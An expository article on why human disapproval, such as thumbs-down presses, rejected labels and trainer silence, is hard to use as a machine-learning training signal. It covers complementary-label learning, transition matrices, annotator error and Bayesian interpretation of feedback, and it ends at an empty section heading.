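# Learning from human negative feedback: why disapproval is hard to use as a training signal

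## What is negative feedback, and how does a learner use it?

In machine learning, negative feedback is any signal from a person that a system's output or action was bad, whether or not the signal includes what would have been better. (In control engineering, the term means a loop that reduces its own deviations, as a thermostat does.) People give negative feedback when they reject a tag on a photo, grab a robot's arm or tell a chat assistant that its answer is wrong. Developers want these signals because users produce them in the course of their own work, so nobody has to pay an annotator, and because the signals come from cases where the system disappointed someone in real use.

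Suppose a user asks an assistant how to get a grease stain out of a wool jumper. The assistant says to blot the stain, cover it with cornflour, rub in washing-up liquid, wash the jumper at 60 degrees and dry it flat. The user presses thumbs-down. The company's log records the question, the answer and the thumbs-down, but not what the user disliked.

A thumbs-down doesn't show which part of an answer was wrong. Suppose one step of a five-step answer says to wash a wool jumper at 60 degrees, which will probably ruin it, and the other four steps are fine. The thumbs-down applies equally to all five. The user may not even have minded the hot wash. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sorted failed answers from the logs of a mainstream Chinese assistant by type and found that wordiness was the most common fault. A thumbs-down also doesn't measure the damage, since a user irritated by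 a chatty opening line presses the same button as one whose jumper has shrunk. Nor does it show what the user wanted instead, which could be a cooler wash, a shorter answer or the name of a dry cleaner.

Other users might also disagree with one user's negative feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, extracted complaints and requests for changes from real conversations and had a language model judge whether each one should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model judged that only 47.9% should. A human reviewer accepted 86% of a sample of these judgements. In their example of a complaint that should not apply to everyone, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan.

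### The forms it takes

A thumbs-down is a *bare verdict*, negative feedback that conveys only "wrong" or "bad". A *correction* also conveys all or part of what the output should have been, such as "wash it at 30" or a rewritten answer. Much everyday disapproval falls between the two. These forms differ considerably in what a learner (the program being trained) can learn from them.

When a system chooses from a fixed list of labels, disapproval without a correction shows only that the chosen label is wrong. If a mail program with four folders files a message under "Résumés" and the user objects, three folders remain possible. Researchers call the rejected folder a *complementary label*, meaning a class to which the example does not belong. The rejection identifies the correct folder if there are only two, but it provides less information as the number of folders grows, and almost none when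 there are a thousand.

In 2007 Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues observed in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning* that learning systems normally let users only reject a prediction or supply the right one. To see what else people would add, they ran an early study, also on mail sorting. They gave thirteen students printed emails, each with the machine's choice of folder and an explanation of it, and let them write comments freely. The students made 331 criticisms and suggestions, over half of them about which words the program should look at. The researchers estimated that only about 27% could have gone into the two algorithms without significant changes, so a correction can easily contain more than a learner can use. The students also disagreed with the machine on 28% of messages, and in roughly one in five of those cases (6% of all messages) the student was wrong, judging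 by where the mailbox's owner had filed the message.

Some feedback arrives before the system has finished. For example, a user might block an action by hitting stop when the assistant is about to order a bottle of wool shampoo. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) separates such interventions from corrections made afterwards, because somebody has to estimate what the system would have gone on to do if the user hadn't intervened. When a correction comes afterwards, the log already contains everything the system did.

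*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a general method for working out what a signal of any form reveals. The method is to identify what else the person could have done and which robot behaviour each option corresponds to. A person who hits the off switch could have left it alone, so stopping at that moment was presumably better than carrying on. A person who supplies an improved movement reveals that the new one is better than the old one. Punishment is harder to interpret because people punish a robot relative to what they expected of it. Disapproval alone reveals only that the behaviour was worse than some alternative, which may exist only in the user's head.

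Complaints in conversation vary the most in how informative they are. "Wool can't take that heat" identifies the fault and suggests part of the remedy, whereas "wrong, try again" conveys only that the answer is wrong. Vague complaints are common. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 users of chat assistants and heard about instructions such as "Improve the flow" and the difficulty of explaining why an answer is wrong.

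Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated how much extra detail in feedback helps. They planted faults in sound answers and asked models to revise them with different amounts of feedback. A small model fixed 49% of the faults with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong and 81% when told how to fix it. For a larger model the figures were 86%, 90%, 93% and 96%. For both models, being told only that something was wrong produced about a third of the improvement that being told how to fix it did. The models used the feedback to revise answers, without any training. The feedback was also always correct, because the faults were planted, whereas real feedback can be wrong.

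Most disapproval is implicit. In a sample of 40,000 sessions, Hong and colleagues counted 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones, but only 199 complaints and 65 presses of the dislike button. Users also skim or leave. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) points out that a button press can be used in training as it is, while an implicit sign must first pass through a model that guesses what it meant, and that model makes errors of its own. For example, a user may rephrase a question because the answer was bad or because the question was badly put.

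### From a press to a training update

The simplest thing to do with a thumbs-down is to train a *classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into classes. Here the input is a question together with its answer, and the classes are "good" and "bad". Most such programs are now neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers known as weights. The network computes one score per class, and a formula known as the *softmax* turns the scores into *class probabilities*: raise e to the power of each score, then divide by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. For K classes with scores s(1) to s(K), the probability of class k is

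p(k) = exp(s(k)) / [exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(K))]

If the network scores the jumper answer 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", the probability of "bad" is 1 / (1 + e), or 0.27. But the user pressed thumbs-down, so the logged label is "bad". A *loss* is a number that measures how badly a prediction fits the label. The usual choice is minus the natural logarithm of the label's probability, which here is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss in steps, each in the direction that reduces it fastest. For this loss, a step of size one raises the score for "bad" by 1 − 0.27 = 0.73 and lowers the score for "good" by the same amount. The scores become 0.73 for "bad" and 0.27 for "good", the probability of "bad" rises to 0.61, and the loss falls to 0.49.

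Real training takes much smaller steps, and it changes the scores indirectly by adjusting the model's weights. All answers share these weights, so one press also shifts the scores of similar answers. Training is meant to have this effect, provided the label is right.

Developers want to minimise the *risk*, or expected loss, which is the classifier's average loss over all the inputs it will receive in use. They cannot compute this, so they minimise the average loss over the examples in their log and assume those examples are representative. That is a large assumption when feedback is voluntary, because users choose which answers to react to.

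To turn a probability into a decision, someone has to set a *decision threshold*, say 0.5, above which the classifier marks an answer as bad. In the example, the jumper answer was a *miss*, a bad output that a classifier passes as good, until one training step raised its probability above the threshold. The opposite error, a good output that a classifier marks as bad, is a *false alarm*. Lowering the threshold generally reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

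Both errors are common in practice. Hong and colleagues asked 26 general-purpose language models to classify 1,000 answers that users had reacted well to and 1,000 that they had reacted badly to. The most accurate of these models, Claude Opus 4.7, wrongly judged 10.9% of the good answers to be bad and missed 38.5% of the bad ones. A model that the team trained on about 17,000 explicit user reactions missed only 27.6% of the bad answers, but it misjudged 17.9% of the good ones. Its overall accuracy was only slightly higher, at 77.2% compared with 75.3%, so the two models differed mainly in which error they made.

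Other systems write or act instead of sorting. Such a system chooses its outputs or actions using a rule called its *policy*, which is usually a neural network. A language model's policy gives a softmax probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by scoring its outputs with a number called the *reward* and updating the policy to make outputs with high rewards more probable. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer about jumpers, so developers train a *reward model* to predict human approval and use its score as the reward.

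The softmax has a further use as a model of the person who gives the feedback. In the scheme of Jeon and colleagues, if r is the reward function the person has in mind, the probability of hitting the off switch is

P(off) = exp(β·r(stop)) / [exp(β·r(stop)) + exp(β·r(continue))]

where β expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the press is a coin toss and carries no information. As β grows, a press comes close to proof that stopping was better. The learner starts with a range of candidate reward functions and, after each press, shifts its belief towards those that rank stopping above continuing.

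### Recognising bad outputs and producing fewer of them

Disapproval can be used to train a classifier that recognises bad outputs, or to penalise the policy that produces them. It is more informative for the classifier, which has only two classes, so "bad" is a complete label. For the policy, it rejects only one of an enormous number of possible outputs. The obvious update is a *negative gradient*, which lowers the probability of the rejected output. But probabilities add up to one, so the probability that output loses must go to others, and the disapproval doesn't indicate which. For a question about laundry, for example, it could go to an answer that recommends washing at 30 degrees or to one that recommends 90.

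Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, tried several ways of using the same feedback data. Crowdworkers held over 14,000 conversations with chatbots, most of which could search the internet, and marked each reply as satisfactory or not. After a bad reply, they also described the fault and, depending on its kind, supplied a better search query, picked out the relevant search result or wrote a better reply. The researchers trained a small classifier on the satisfactory-or-not labels alone and used it to choose among several candidate replies from the chatbot. This reranking leaves the chatbot itself unchanged and fails whenever every candidate is bad. They also trained the chatbot to imitate the candidates that the classifier ranked highest. With this method the labels did change the chatbot, but only by supplying examples of what to do.

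The design that worked best with bare verdicts came from *DIRECTOR* (2022), which attaches a classifier to the language model. At each token, the system combines the language model's probability with the classifier's estimate that the token is acceptable. Bad examples train only the classifier. Feedback about which component had failed, such as the search query, helped more than bare verdicts or free-text comments.

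Unlike these methods, *The CRINGE Loss* (2022) directly penalises the generator's own probability for a bad reply. It trains the generator on good sequences in the ordinary way and adds a loss that lowers the probability of the tokens in bad ones. A recogniser is easier to train on bare verdicts than a generator, but it can do less. It can hold back the advice to wash at 60 degrees without being able to write the advice to wash at 30. A reward model is a recogniser whose scores are used to train the generator, so its misses and false alarms affect what the generator learns.

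Four difficulties affect all of these methods. First, a rejection carries little information, because it rules out one output without showing which other output would be right. Second, reports are sparse. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found thumbs ratings, up or down, on 0.6% of turns in the logs of a coding assistant inside Google. Third, reports are noisy, partly because users cannot report failures they cannot see. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) trained a small model on the reactions of simulated customers who could not see whether their task was done. Of the attempts selected for training, 80% were failures for which the customer had said thank you. Fourth, the two kinds of error seldom do equal harm, yet the ordinary loss treats them alike. Accepting an answer that recommends a 60-degree wash ruins a jumper, while flagging a sound answer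 wastes a minute.

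## How much does "that answer is wrong" tell a classifier?

Suppose a classifier has to choose between K classes and starts with no reason to prefer any of them. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Identifying one of K equally likely classes takes log2(K) bits. After somebody rejects a class, K − 1 remain, so the rejection has supplied

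log2(K) − log2(K − 1) = log2(K / (K − 1)) bits

| Number of classes | Bits from a rejection | Bits from a true label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 6.6 |

With ten classes, a true label carries as much information as about 22 rejections, and with 100 classes as much as about 460.

Repeated rejections of the same example become more informative as fewer options remain. With ten classes, the first rejection supplies 0.15 bits, and the ninth, which identifies the class, supplies a full bit. Usually, though, each example gets only one rejection, so the learner has to combine evidence across similar examples. If 900 photos of ships each get one rejection, chosen at random from the nine wrong classes, about 100 rejections will be for "truck", about 100 for "cat" and so on, but none will be for "ship". Together the rejections reveal the class, although no single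 one does. Researchers call this kind of training *complementary-label learning*. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026), a review of the wider field, defines it to include anything from one rejected class per example to all but one.

Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Learning from Complementary Labels* and tested it on handwritten digits, with 500 training images per digit and one randomly chosen wrong class attached to each image. A simple linear classifier reached about 95% accuracy with three digits and about 57% with all ten. Ten digits are harder to tell apart than three even with ordinary labels, so the weak labels don't explain all of that drop. But the paper's theoretical guarantee also weakens as classes are added. The paper proves that the gap between the learned classifier and the best available one shrinks in proportion to one over the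 square root of the number of examples. The bound on this gap includes a factor of at least K − 1, where K is the number of classes, so going from three classes to ten takes at least 20 times as many examples to get the same guarantee.

Rejections are quick to collect. Ishida and colleagues suggested showing a worker one random class and asking whether the image belongs to it, which takes less time than searching a long list. With ten classes, the answer is "no" nine times out of ten, and the average question yields 0.47 bits, most of it from the occasional "yes". *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (2026) describes a method that asks whether the true class is in a random set of classes. A "no" then rejects the whole set, and if the set contains half the classes, either answer yields one bit. *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (2019)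 gives training methods for examples that come with several rejections. Users of a product, however, mostly react to the system's own guess, so its guesses determine which questions they answer.

### Estimating the true loss from rejections

Ordinary training uses the loss on the true class, but a rejection doesn't reveal which class is true. Ishida and colleagues showed in 2017 that rejections alone are enough to estimate the average loss, though only for certain loss functions. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to any loss, including the logarithmic loss that most neural networks use. The derivation assumes that annotators never reject the true class and choose among the wrong classes with equal probability.

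Let t(k) be the true probability that an input belongs to class k, and let ℓ(k) be the loss the model would incur if k were the label. An annotator can reject class r only if the true class is something else, which has probability 1 − t(r), and must then pick r from the K − 1 wrong classes. So the probability of a rejection of r is

c(r) = (1 − t(r)) / (K − 1)

which rearranges to t(r) = 1 − (K − 1)·c(r). The quantity that training should minimise is the expected loss, the sum of t(k)·ℓ(k) over all classes. Substituting for t(k) turns it into

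[ℓ(1) + … + ℓ(K)] − (K − 1) × [c(1)·ℓ(1) + … + c(K)·ℓ(K)]

The second bracket is the average loss on the rejected class, and a developer can estimate that from data. So each example with rejected class r gets the score

ℓ(1) + … + ℓ(K) − (K − 1)·ℓ(r)

and the average score equals, in expectation, the average loss that true labels would have given. Statisticians call an estimate with this property *unbiased*.

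A mail program has three folders, Bills, Travel and Résumés, and a message is a bill. The model gives the folders probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the losses are 0.357, 1.609 and 2.303, which add up to 4.269. The true loss is 0.357, the loss for Bills. If the user rejects Travel, the score is 4.269 − 2 × 1.609, or 1.05. If the user rejects Résumés, it is 4.269 − 2 × 2.303, or −0.34. The two rejections are equally likely, and their scores average 0.36, which is the true loss rounded to two decimal places.

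One of the two scores is negative, even though a logarithmic loss never is. When the user rejects Résumés, the formula adds the loss on Résumés once and subtracts it twice. That loss grows without limit as the probability of Résumés approaches zero, so the score can fall without limit. If the model cuts Résumés from 0.1 to 0.001 and gives the difference to Bills, the score drops from −0.34 to about −5.1. If it gives the difference to Travel, which is the wrong folder, the score drops slightly further, to −5.3. So training can keep improving the score without teaching the model where the message belongs.

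This would not happen with unlimited data, because Travel would be rejected for some very similar bills, which would have the opposite effect. In a real log, each message has only one rejection, which a flexible network can memorise. In the 2019 experiments on handwritten digits, the training loss of a linear model fell below zero after about 100 passes through the data. Accuracy on new images peaked at about the same point, then slowly declined. A small neural network's training loss fell below zero much sooner, and its accuracy fell sharply.

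Ishida and colleagues responded by splitting the total into one part per true class. The part for Bills estimates how much loss the real bills contribute. It is the loss for the label "Bills" averaged over all messages, minus K − 1 times the share of that average that comes from messages whose users rejected Bills. A real contribution can't be negative, so their first fix, the *non-negative correction*, replaces any negative part with zero. This stops further damage on that batch of examples but doesn't undo any. Their second fix undoes some of the damage by taking a training step in the opposite direction when a part falls below zero, which raises it again. With neural networks, the uncorrected version did worst, the non-negative correction did better, and the reversed step did best for most of training. However, the corrected loss is no longer unbiased.

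Accepting a loss that is wrong on average may be worthwhile more generally. Chou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead*, traced the overfitting to variance. Training steps computed from the unbiased formula are right on average, but they vary so much that most point far from the right direction. Chou and colleagues proposed simpler losses that are wrong on average but much steadier. One is −ln(1 − p(r)), which penalises the model for any probability it gives to the rejected class and can't go below zero. For the bill it gives 0.22 or 0.11 depending on the rejection, an average of 0.16 instead of the true 0.36.

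The steadier loss is more accurate on harder images. Ye, Mai and colleagues (2024) compared 14 methods on the same data in *libcll*, a software toolkit for this field. One test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, with error-free random rejections. The loss of Chou and colleagues reached 65.5% accuracy, compared with 58.0% for the unbiased formula with reversed steps and 46.8% for the formula with the non-negative correction. On handwritten digits, all three scored between 92% and 95%.

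### When annotators have favourite rejections

People don't reject wrong classes at random. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels*, give the example of an annotator looking at a meerkat who knows monkeys better than prairie dogs, and so is likelier to answer "not a monkey". A *transition matrix* records such habits as a table of the probability that each label is recorded, given each true class. For the three mail folders it might look like this:

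| True folder | User rejects Bills | User rejects Travel | User rejects Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Travel | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Résumés | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The zeros on the diagonal mean that users never reject the right folder. If they sometimes do, the diagonal holds the error rates.

Yu and colleagues train with a method called *forward correction*. The model first predicts the true class as usual. The method then multiplies those probabilities by the matrix to predict which class the annotator will reject, and it computes the loss on that second prediction:

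q(r) = T(1, r)·p(1) + … + T(K, r)·p(K), with loss −ln q(r)

Here T(k, r) is the entry in row k and column r. For the model that gave the folders 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the predicted probability that the user rejects Résumés is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.17. Of this, 0.07 comes from the case where the message is a bill and 0.10 from the case where it concerns travel. So when the user rejects Résumés, Travel becomes more likely than Bills, even though the model had given Bills 0.7. If the user chose at random which wrong folder to reject, Bills would have stayed well ahead after the same rejection. Uneven habits therefore make rejections more informative, provided the learner has the right values for T.

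Yu and colleagues point out that rejections alone can't determine the matrix, because they don't show how common each true class is. They therefore collect five or ten unmistakable examples of each class with true labels, train a network to predict rejections, and use its predictions on those examples to estimate the matrix. The estimate can be poor. On CIFAR-10 with random rejections, forward correction reached 73.4% accuracy with the correct matrix and 43.0% with an estimated one. Training on true labels gave 90.8%.

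### What human annotators rejected

All of these results used synthetic rejections, which a program generates from true labels. For *CLImage* (2023), Wang, Mai and colleagues collected rejections from people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They used photos whose true classes were already known, so that they could count the annotators' mistakes. Three annotators saw each photo, and each picked any wrong class from a fresh random draw of four. Annotators earned three cents for every ten photos. The team had hoped to use 100 classes, but settled for ten and twenty after finding that existing methods couldn't produce a useful classifier for 100 even from error-free synthetic rejections.

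Annotators wrongly rejected the true class in 2.8% to 5.2% of cases, depending on the dataset. These rates are less impressive than they look, because rejecting a class at random would be wrong only 10% of the time with ten classes and 5% with twenty. On the ten-class CIFAR photos, annotators were wrong 3.9% of the time, about 61% less often than random rejection would be. People who give ordinary labels to the same photos make 80% fewer errors than random labelling would.

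Annotators also rejected some labels more readily than others. They often rejected "airplane" and "automobile" on the CIFAR photos, and "pizza" and "torch" on another set, but avoided less familiar words such as "cardigan" and "alp". Their choices also depended on the photo. When it showed a vehicle, they tended to reject animals.

The table gives the accuracy of forward correction on error-free synthetic rejections and on human rejections. For the human rejections, the method either assumed random choice or used the matrix that the researchers measured using the true labels.

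| Photos | Synthetic rejections | Human rejections, random choice assumed | Human rejections, measured matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, 10 classes | 64.2% | 34.8% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR, 20 classes | 21.5% | 8.0% | 20.3% |
| MicroImageNet, 10 classes | 36.3% | 23.9% | 30.2% |
| MicroImageNet, 20 classes | 12.6% | 6.3% | 10.6% |

With true labels the same network reached 82.8% on the ten-class CIFAR photos and about 64% on each of the twenty-class sets.

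To find the cause, Wang and colleagues changed one property of the human CIFAR rejections at a time. They first replaced each rejection with a random draw from the measured matrix, so that it depended only on the photo's class, not the individual photo. Accuracy changed by at most 3.5 percentage points. As they then deleted more of the wrong rejections, accuracy rose towards the level reached with synthetic ones. Finally, they added the same amount of error to synthetic random rejections, and accuracy fell in almost the same way as it had with the human ones. They concluded that errors caused most of the drop, while the annotators' favourites mainly made overfitting worse. The twenty-class results fit this less neatly, because giving the method the matrix recovered nearly all the lost accuracy without removing any errors. But the matrix includes the error rates, so a developer without true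 labels wouldn't have it.

Errors in under 4% of labels can do so much harm partly because a wrong rejection trains the model to lower the probability of the right answer, and partly because correct rejections carry so little information to begin with. Suppose there are ten classes, and annotators reject the true one 3.9% of the time and otherwise reject a wrong one at random. A rejection then supplies 0.038 bits of information, about a quarter of the 0.152 bits it would supply without errors. At an error rate of 10%, it supplies none, because annotators reject the true class as often as any other.

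Methods designed for noisy rejections didn't solve the problem. One reached 59% accuracy when trained on error-free synthetic rejections, about 41% on synthetic rejections with random errors, and only about 20% on human rejections, so human mistakes evidently differ from random ones. Using three rejections per photo instead of one raised accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR photos from 39% to 50%, with the measured matrix and with training stopped at the best moment.

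Finding that best moment is also difficult. Developers normally set aside some labelled examples, called a *validation set*, to decide when to stop training and which settings to use. Without true labels, they can apply the unbiased formula to the error rate instead. For ten classes, the formula counts an example as 9 errors if the model predicts the rejected class and as 0 otherwise. The resulting estimate is right on average but very imprecise. For a model with a true error rate of 35%, 5,000 validation photos give a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for true labels. Wrong rejections make the estimate worse. Annotators mistakenly rejected the true class on 3.9% of photos, and a perfect classifier would predict the rejected class on all of these. The formula multiplies that 3.9% by nine, giving the perfect classifier an apparent error rate of 35% unless the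 developer knows about the mistakes and corrects for them.

Wang and colleagues tested the practical effect by choosing one setting, the learning rate, with rejections alone. Accuracy was up to about 5 points lower on human data and up to 12 points lower on synthetic data than when they used true labels to choose it. The accuracies in the table come from learning rates chosen with true labels, as is usual in this field, so they are somewhat optimistic.

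Removing mistaken rejections helps a great deal, as expected if errors are the main problem. Mai, Lin and Nguyen (2026), in *CAVA*, compare each photo with 2,000 correctly labelled ones. If it most resembles the class its annotator rejected, they treat the rejection as a mistake. On the human-labelled ten-class CIFAR photos, deleting these suspected mistakes raised one method's accuracy from 42.4% to 80.0%. Reusing the rejected classes as true labels raised it to 85.7%, because a rejection known to be wrong identifies the right class exactly, which provides 3.3 bits of information. Simply training on the 2,000 correct labels would give 71.5%. However, the main results compare photos using a network that had already learned from the training photos' true labels, so they show roughly the best the method could do.

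### Restricting what annotators may reject

When there are many classes, a classifier learns little from random rejections, even if they are all correct. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (Mai, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier trained on random rejections with forward correction reached only 5.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Restricting which classes an annotator could reject, a method the paper calls *bias-induced constrained labelling*, raised accuracy to 46.7%. On a dataset with 200 classes, it raised accuracy from 4.0% to 32.2%.

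A rejection can tell a classifier more when annotators have fewer classes to choose from. Suppose each of 100 classes has its own fixed list of four classes that annotators may reject. Each class then appears on four lists on average, so if an annotator rejects "truck", the photo must belong to one of the roughly four classes whose lists include "truck". Narrowing 100 possibilities to about four provides around 4.6 bits of information. If annotators instead choose at random from all the wrong classes, rejecting "truck" leaves the other 99 classes possible and provides only 0.014 bits.

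Yu and colleagues had already seen this effect in 2017. When they limited each class to five possible rejections on CIFAR-100, they got 62.8% accuracy, not far below the 69.6% they got from true labels. But they chose the five rejections by true class, which nobody knows in a real labelling project. Mai and colleagues replace the true class with a guess. A network trained without labels converts each photo into a list of numbers, and a standard algorithm uses these lists to group similar photos into as many clusters as there are classes. Each cluster gets four random classes, and for each photo the annotator picks one of the four that doesn't fit. The researchers then estimate the transition matrix from five true labels per class and train with forward correction.

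The clusters are imperfect, so the gain is smaller than 4.6 bits. On CIFAR-100 the researchers measured 2.1 bits per rejection, compared with 0.18 for random rejections. The random figure is well above the theoretical 0.014, probably because estimating thousands of probabilities from 50,000 labels inflates the result. On CIFAR-10 they measured 1.1 bits for their own rejections, 0.15 for random ones and 0.08 for the human ones in *CLImage*. The human figure is about twice what random choice with the same error rate would give, so the annotators' preference for certain labels made up for some of the information lost to their mistakes.

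Most of the extra information comes from the lists, and very little from the annotator's judgement. In one test on twenty classes, the researchers gave each true class a list of four wrong classes and replaced the annotator with a program that picked from the list at random. Accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 68.9% with the real annotator. With 100 classes the annotator matters even less, because a random pick from four random classes is the true one only 1% of the time. The rejected class mainly indicates which cluster the photo came from, and the five true labels per class help to interpret it.

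Those few true labels may also help more than the restriction does. As a control, Mai and colleagues trained directly on five true labels per class and added random, error-free rejections for all the other photos. This reached 44.5% on CIFAR-100, only 2.2 points below their main result, even though the control used a smaller network. With that same network, restricted rejections scored 44.8%, almost the same as the control. The restriction had a clearer advantage with 200 classes, at 31.1% against 27.2%.

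The restriction can also reduce accuracy if the learning method doesn't account for it. *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (Wang, Ishida and colleagues, 2023) describes an estimator that needs no transition matrix. It treats each class as a separate two-class problem, with known non-members on one side and unlabelled examples on the other, much as in positive-unlabelled learning. It assumes that the class an annotator rejects is unrelated to the photo, and the lists are designed to break this assumption. On twenty classes, the estimator's accuracy fell from 17.5% with random rejections to 5.0% with restricted ones, which is no better than guessing.

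The annotators were vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. Their rejections were wrong at most 0.8% of the time, well below the human rates, but the models were sensitive to the prompt's wording. Asking the model to reply with an option's number instead of its name halved the information per rejection on CIFAR-100 and lowered accuracy by about 8 points. Mai and colleagues leave human annotators to future work. Applying the idea to users' complaints would be even harder, because users reject whatever the system has just given them, so a developer could restrict what they reject only by restricting what the system outputs.

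## What do people mean by disapproval, and by saying nothing?

A rejected label always means the same thing, unless the rejection was a mistake. Disapproval is harder to interpret when someone teaches an *agent*, a program that takes one action after another, because the teacher uses a single button or slider for several purposes. Most of the evidence comes from experiments between 2006 and 2019 in which people trained game characters and small robots with praise and blame. The agents are long obsolete, but the teachers were ordinary people, whose habits have probably changed much less.

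In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people tried to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. Players could only drag the mouse up for a positive message or down for a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1, and click on an object to show that the message was about it. Sophie used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much long-run reward will follow each action in each situation. The algorithm treated every message as ordinary reward and ignored which object it was about. All but one of the players still taught Sophie the task.

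On average, 69.8% of players' messages were positive. The researchers first suspected that this was because Sophie was improving, but most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong. Some players said they thought praise would teach the agent better. Others may have given up on scolding because a Q-learning agent shows no immediate reaction to it. Either way, a log with few complaints doesn't show that the behaviour was good.

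Many players also praised actions Sophie hadn't taken yet. Fifteen of the 18 sent positive messages about the bowl or the baking tray while it sat empty on the shelf, presumably meaning "pick this up". The algorithm couldn't represent that meaning, and it credited the praise to whatever Sophie had just done. For eight players, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the one Sophie had last used. Several players noticed that these messages "did not seem to be working", and many stopped sending them.

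Later work suggests that the players were right to want to give directions. In *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening and Feigh, 2019), people trained one agent with spoken advice such as "move right" and another with spoken approval or disapproval. The agent that took advice earned more reward and frustrated its teachers less. In *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025), hints such as "more to the left" worked as well as good-or-bad scores but needed only about a fifth as many labels in a billiards game and about a tenth as many in a robot navigation task. A program generated the labels in both *CueLearner* tasks, so the results measure how much information a hint contains, not how well people give hints.

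### When the trainer does nothing

Dog trainers often respond to a mistake by withholding a treat. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues point out that a trainer who neither rewards the dog nor says "no" could mean "try something else" or "keep going and you'll get your reward eventually". The meaning depends on the trainer's habits.

In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), Loftin, Peng and colleagues studied these habits with a cartoon dog guarding a field. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of twelve points around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. A volunteer trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. In 125 of 227 sessions, the trainers rewarded most correct moves and stayed silent after most wrong ones. In 93 sessions they usually responded to both. In 6 they mainly punished,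 and in 3 they rarely responded.

The researchers had recruited partly from dog-training forums, which probably explains the preference for rewards. In 151 of 178 sessions with the same dog, paid workers on Mechanical Turk usually responded to both kinds of move. A learner that always interprets silence the same way would therefore misread many trainers.

Their algorithm, *Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning* or SABL, starts from a model of the trainer. The trainer judges whether a move was right and makes a mistake with probability ε. Then she decides whether to respond. Let m(right) be the probability that she stays silent after a move she thinks is right, and m(wrong) the probability that she stays silent after one she thinks is wrong. The probability of silence is then

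after a right move: (1 − ε)·m(right) + ε·m(wrong)

after a wrong move: ε·m(right) + (1 − ε)·m(wrong)

Suppose a rat appears on the left for the first time, the dog runs left and the trainer does nothing. The learner begins with no preference among the four directions, so it gives "left" a probability of 0.25. Let ε be 0.1. For a trainer who usually praises and rarely scolds, with m(right) = 0.1 and m(wrong) = 0.9, silence has a probability of 0.18 if left was right and 0.82 if it was wrong. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that left was right:

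0.25 × 0.18 / (0.25 × 0.18 + 0.75 × 0.82) = 0.07

The same silence from other trainers leads to quite different conclusions:

| Trainer's habit | Chance of silence if left was right | Chance of silence if left was wrong | Probability that left was right, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises, rarely scolds | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Usually does both | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Scolds, rarely praises | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

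If the trainer who rarely scolds said "no", the probability would fall to 0.04, so her silence is almost as strong a sign of disapproval. After a wrong move, she is also about nine times as likely to stay silent as to say "no".

In practice nobody tells the learner which kind of trainer it has. A second version, I-SABL, works this out during training. It starts with a guess at the right move for each rat position and checks which silence habits would best explain the trainer's responses so far. Using those habits, it gives each possible move a score:

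α × (praises − scoldings) + β × silences

The move with the highest score becomes the new guess for that position, and the algorithm repeats both steps until the guesses stop changing. The weight α is positive as long as the trainer is right more often than not. β is positive if she tends to go quiet after right moves and negative if she tends to go quiet after wrong ones.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues tested both versions with people in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014). SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two learners that treated praise and blame as numbers and averaged them. This version of SABL ignored silence because it assumed that trainers usually respond to both kinds of move, so the comparison is weak evidence about silence. A second study is a better test. In it, I-SABL learned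 the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Only 26 people finished training at least one dog in that study. Nearly all of them had experience with real dogs, so their silence was unusually informative.

The model also assumes that the trainer is watching. If a trainer who usually praises correct actions leaves the room, I-SABL will treat each silence as evidence that the dog's last action was wrong. Learning from feedback that is missing for such reasons requires other statistical methods.

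### Three ways to use a "no"

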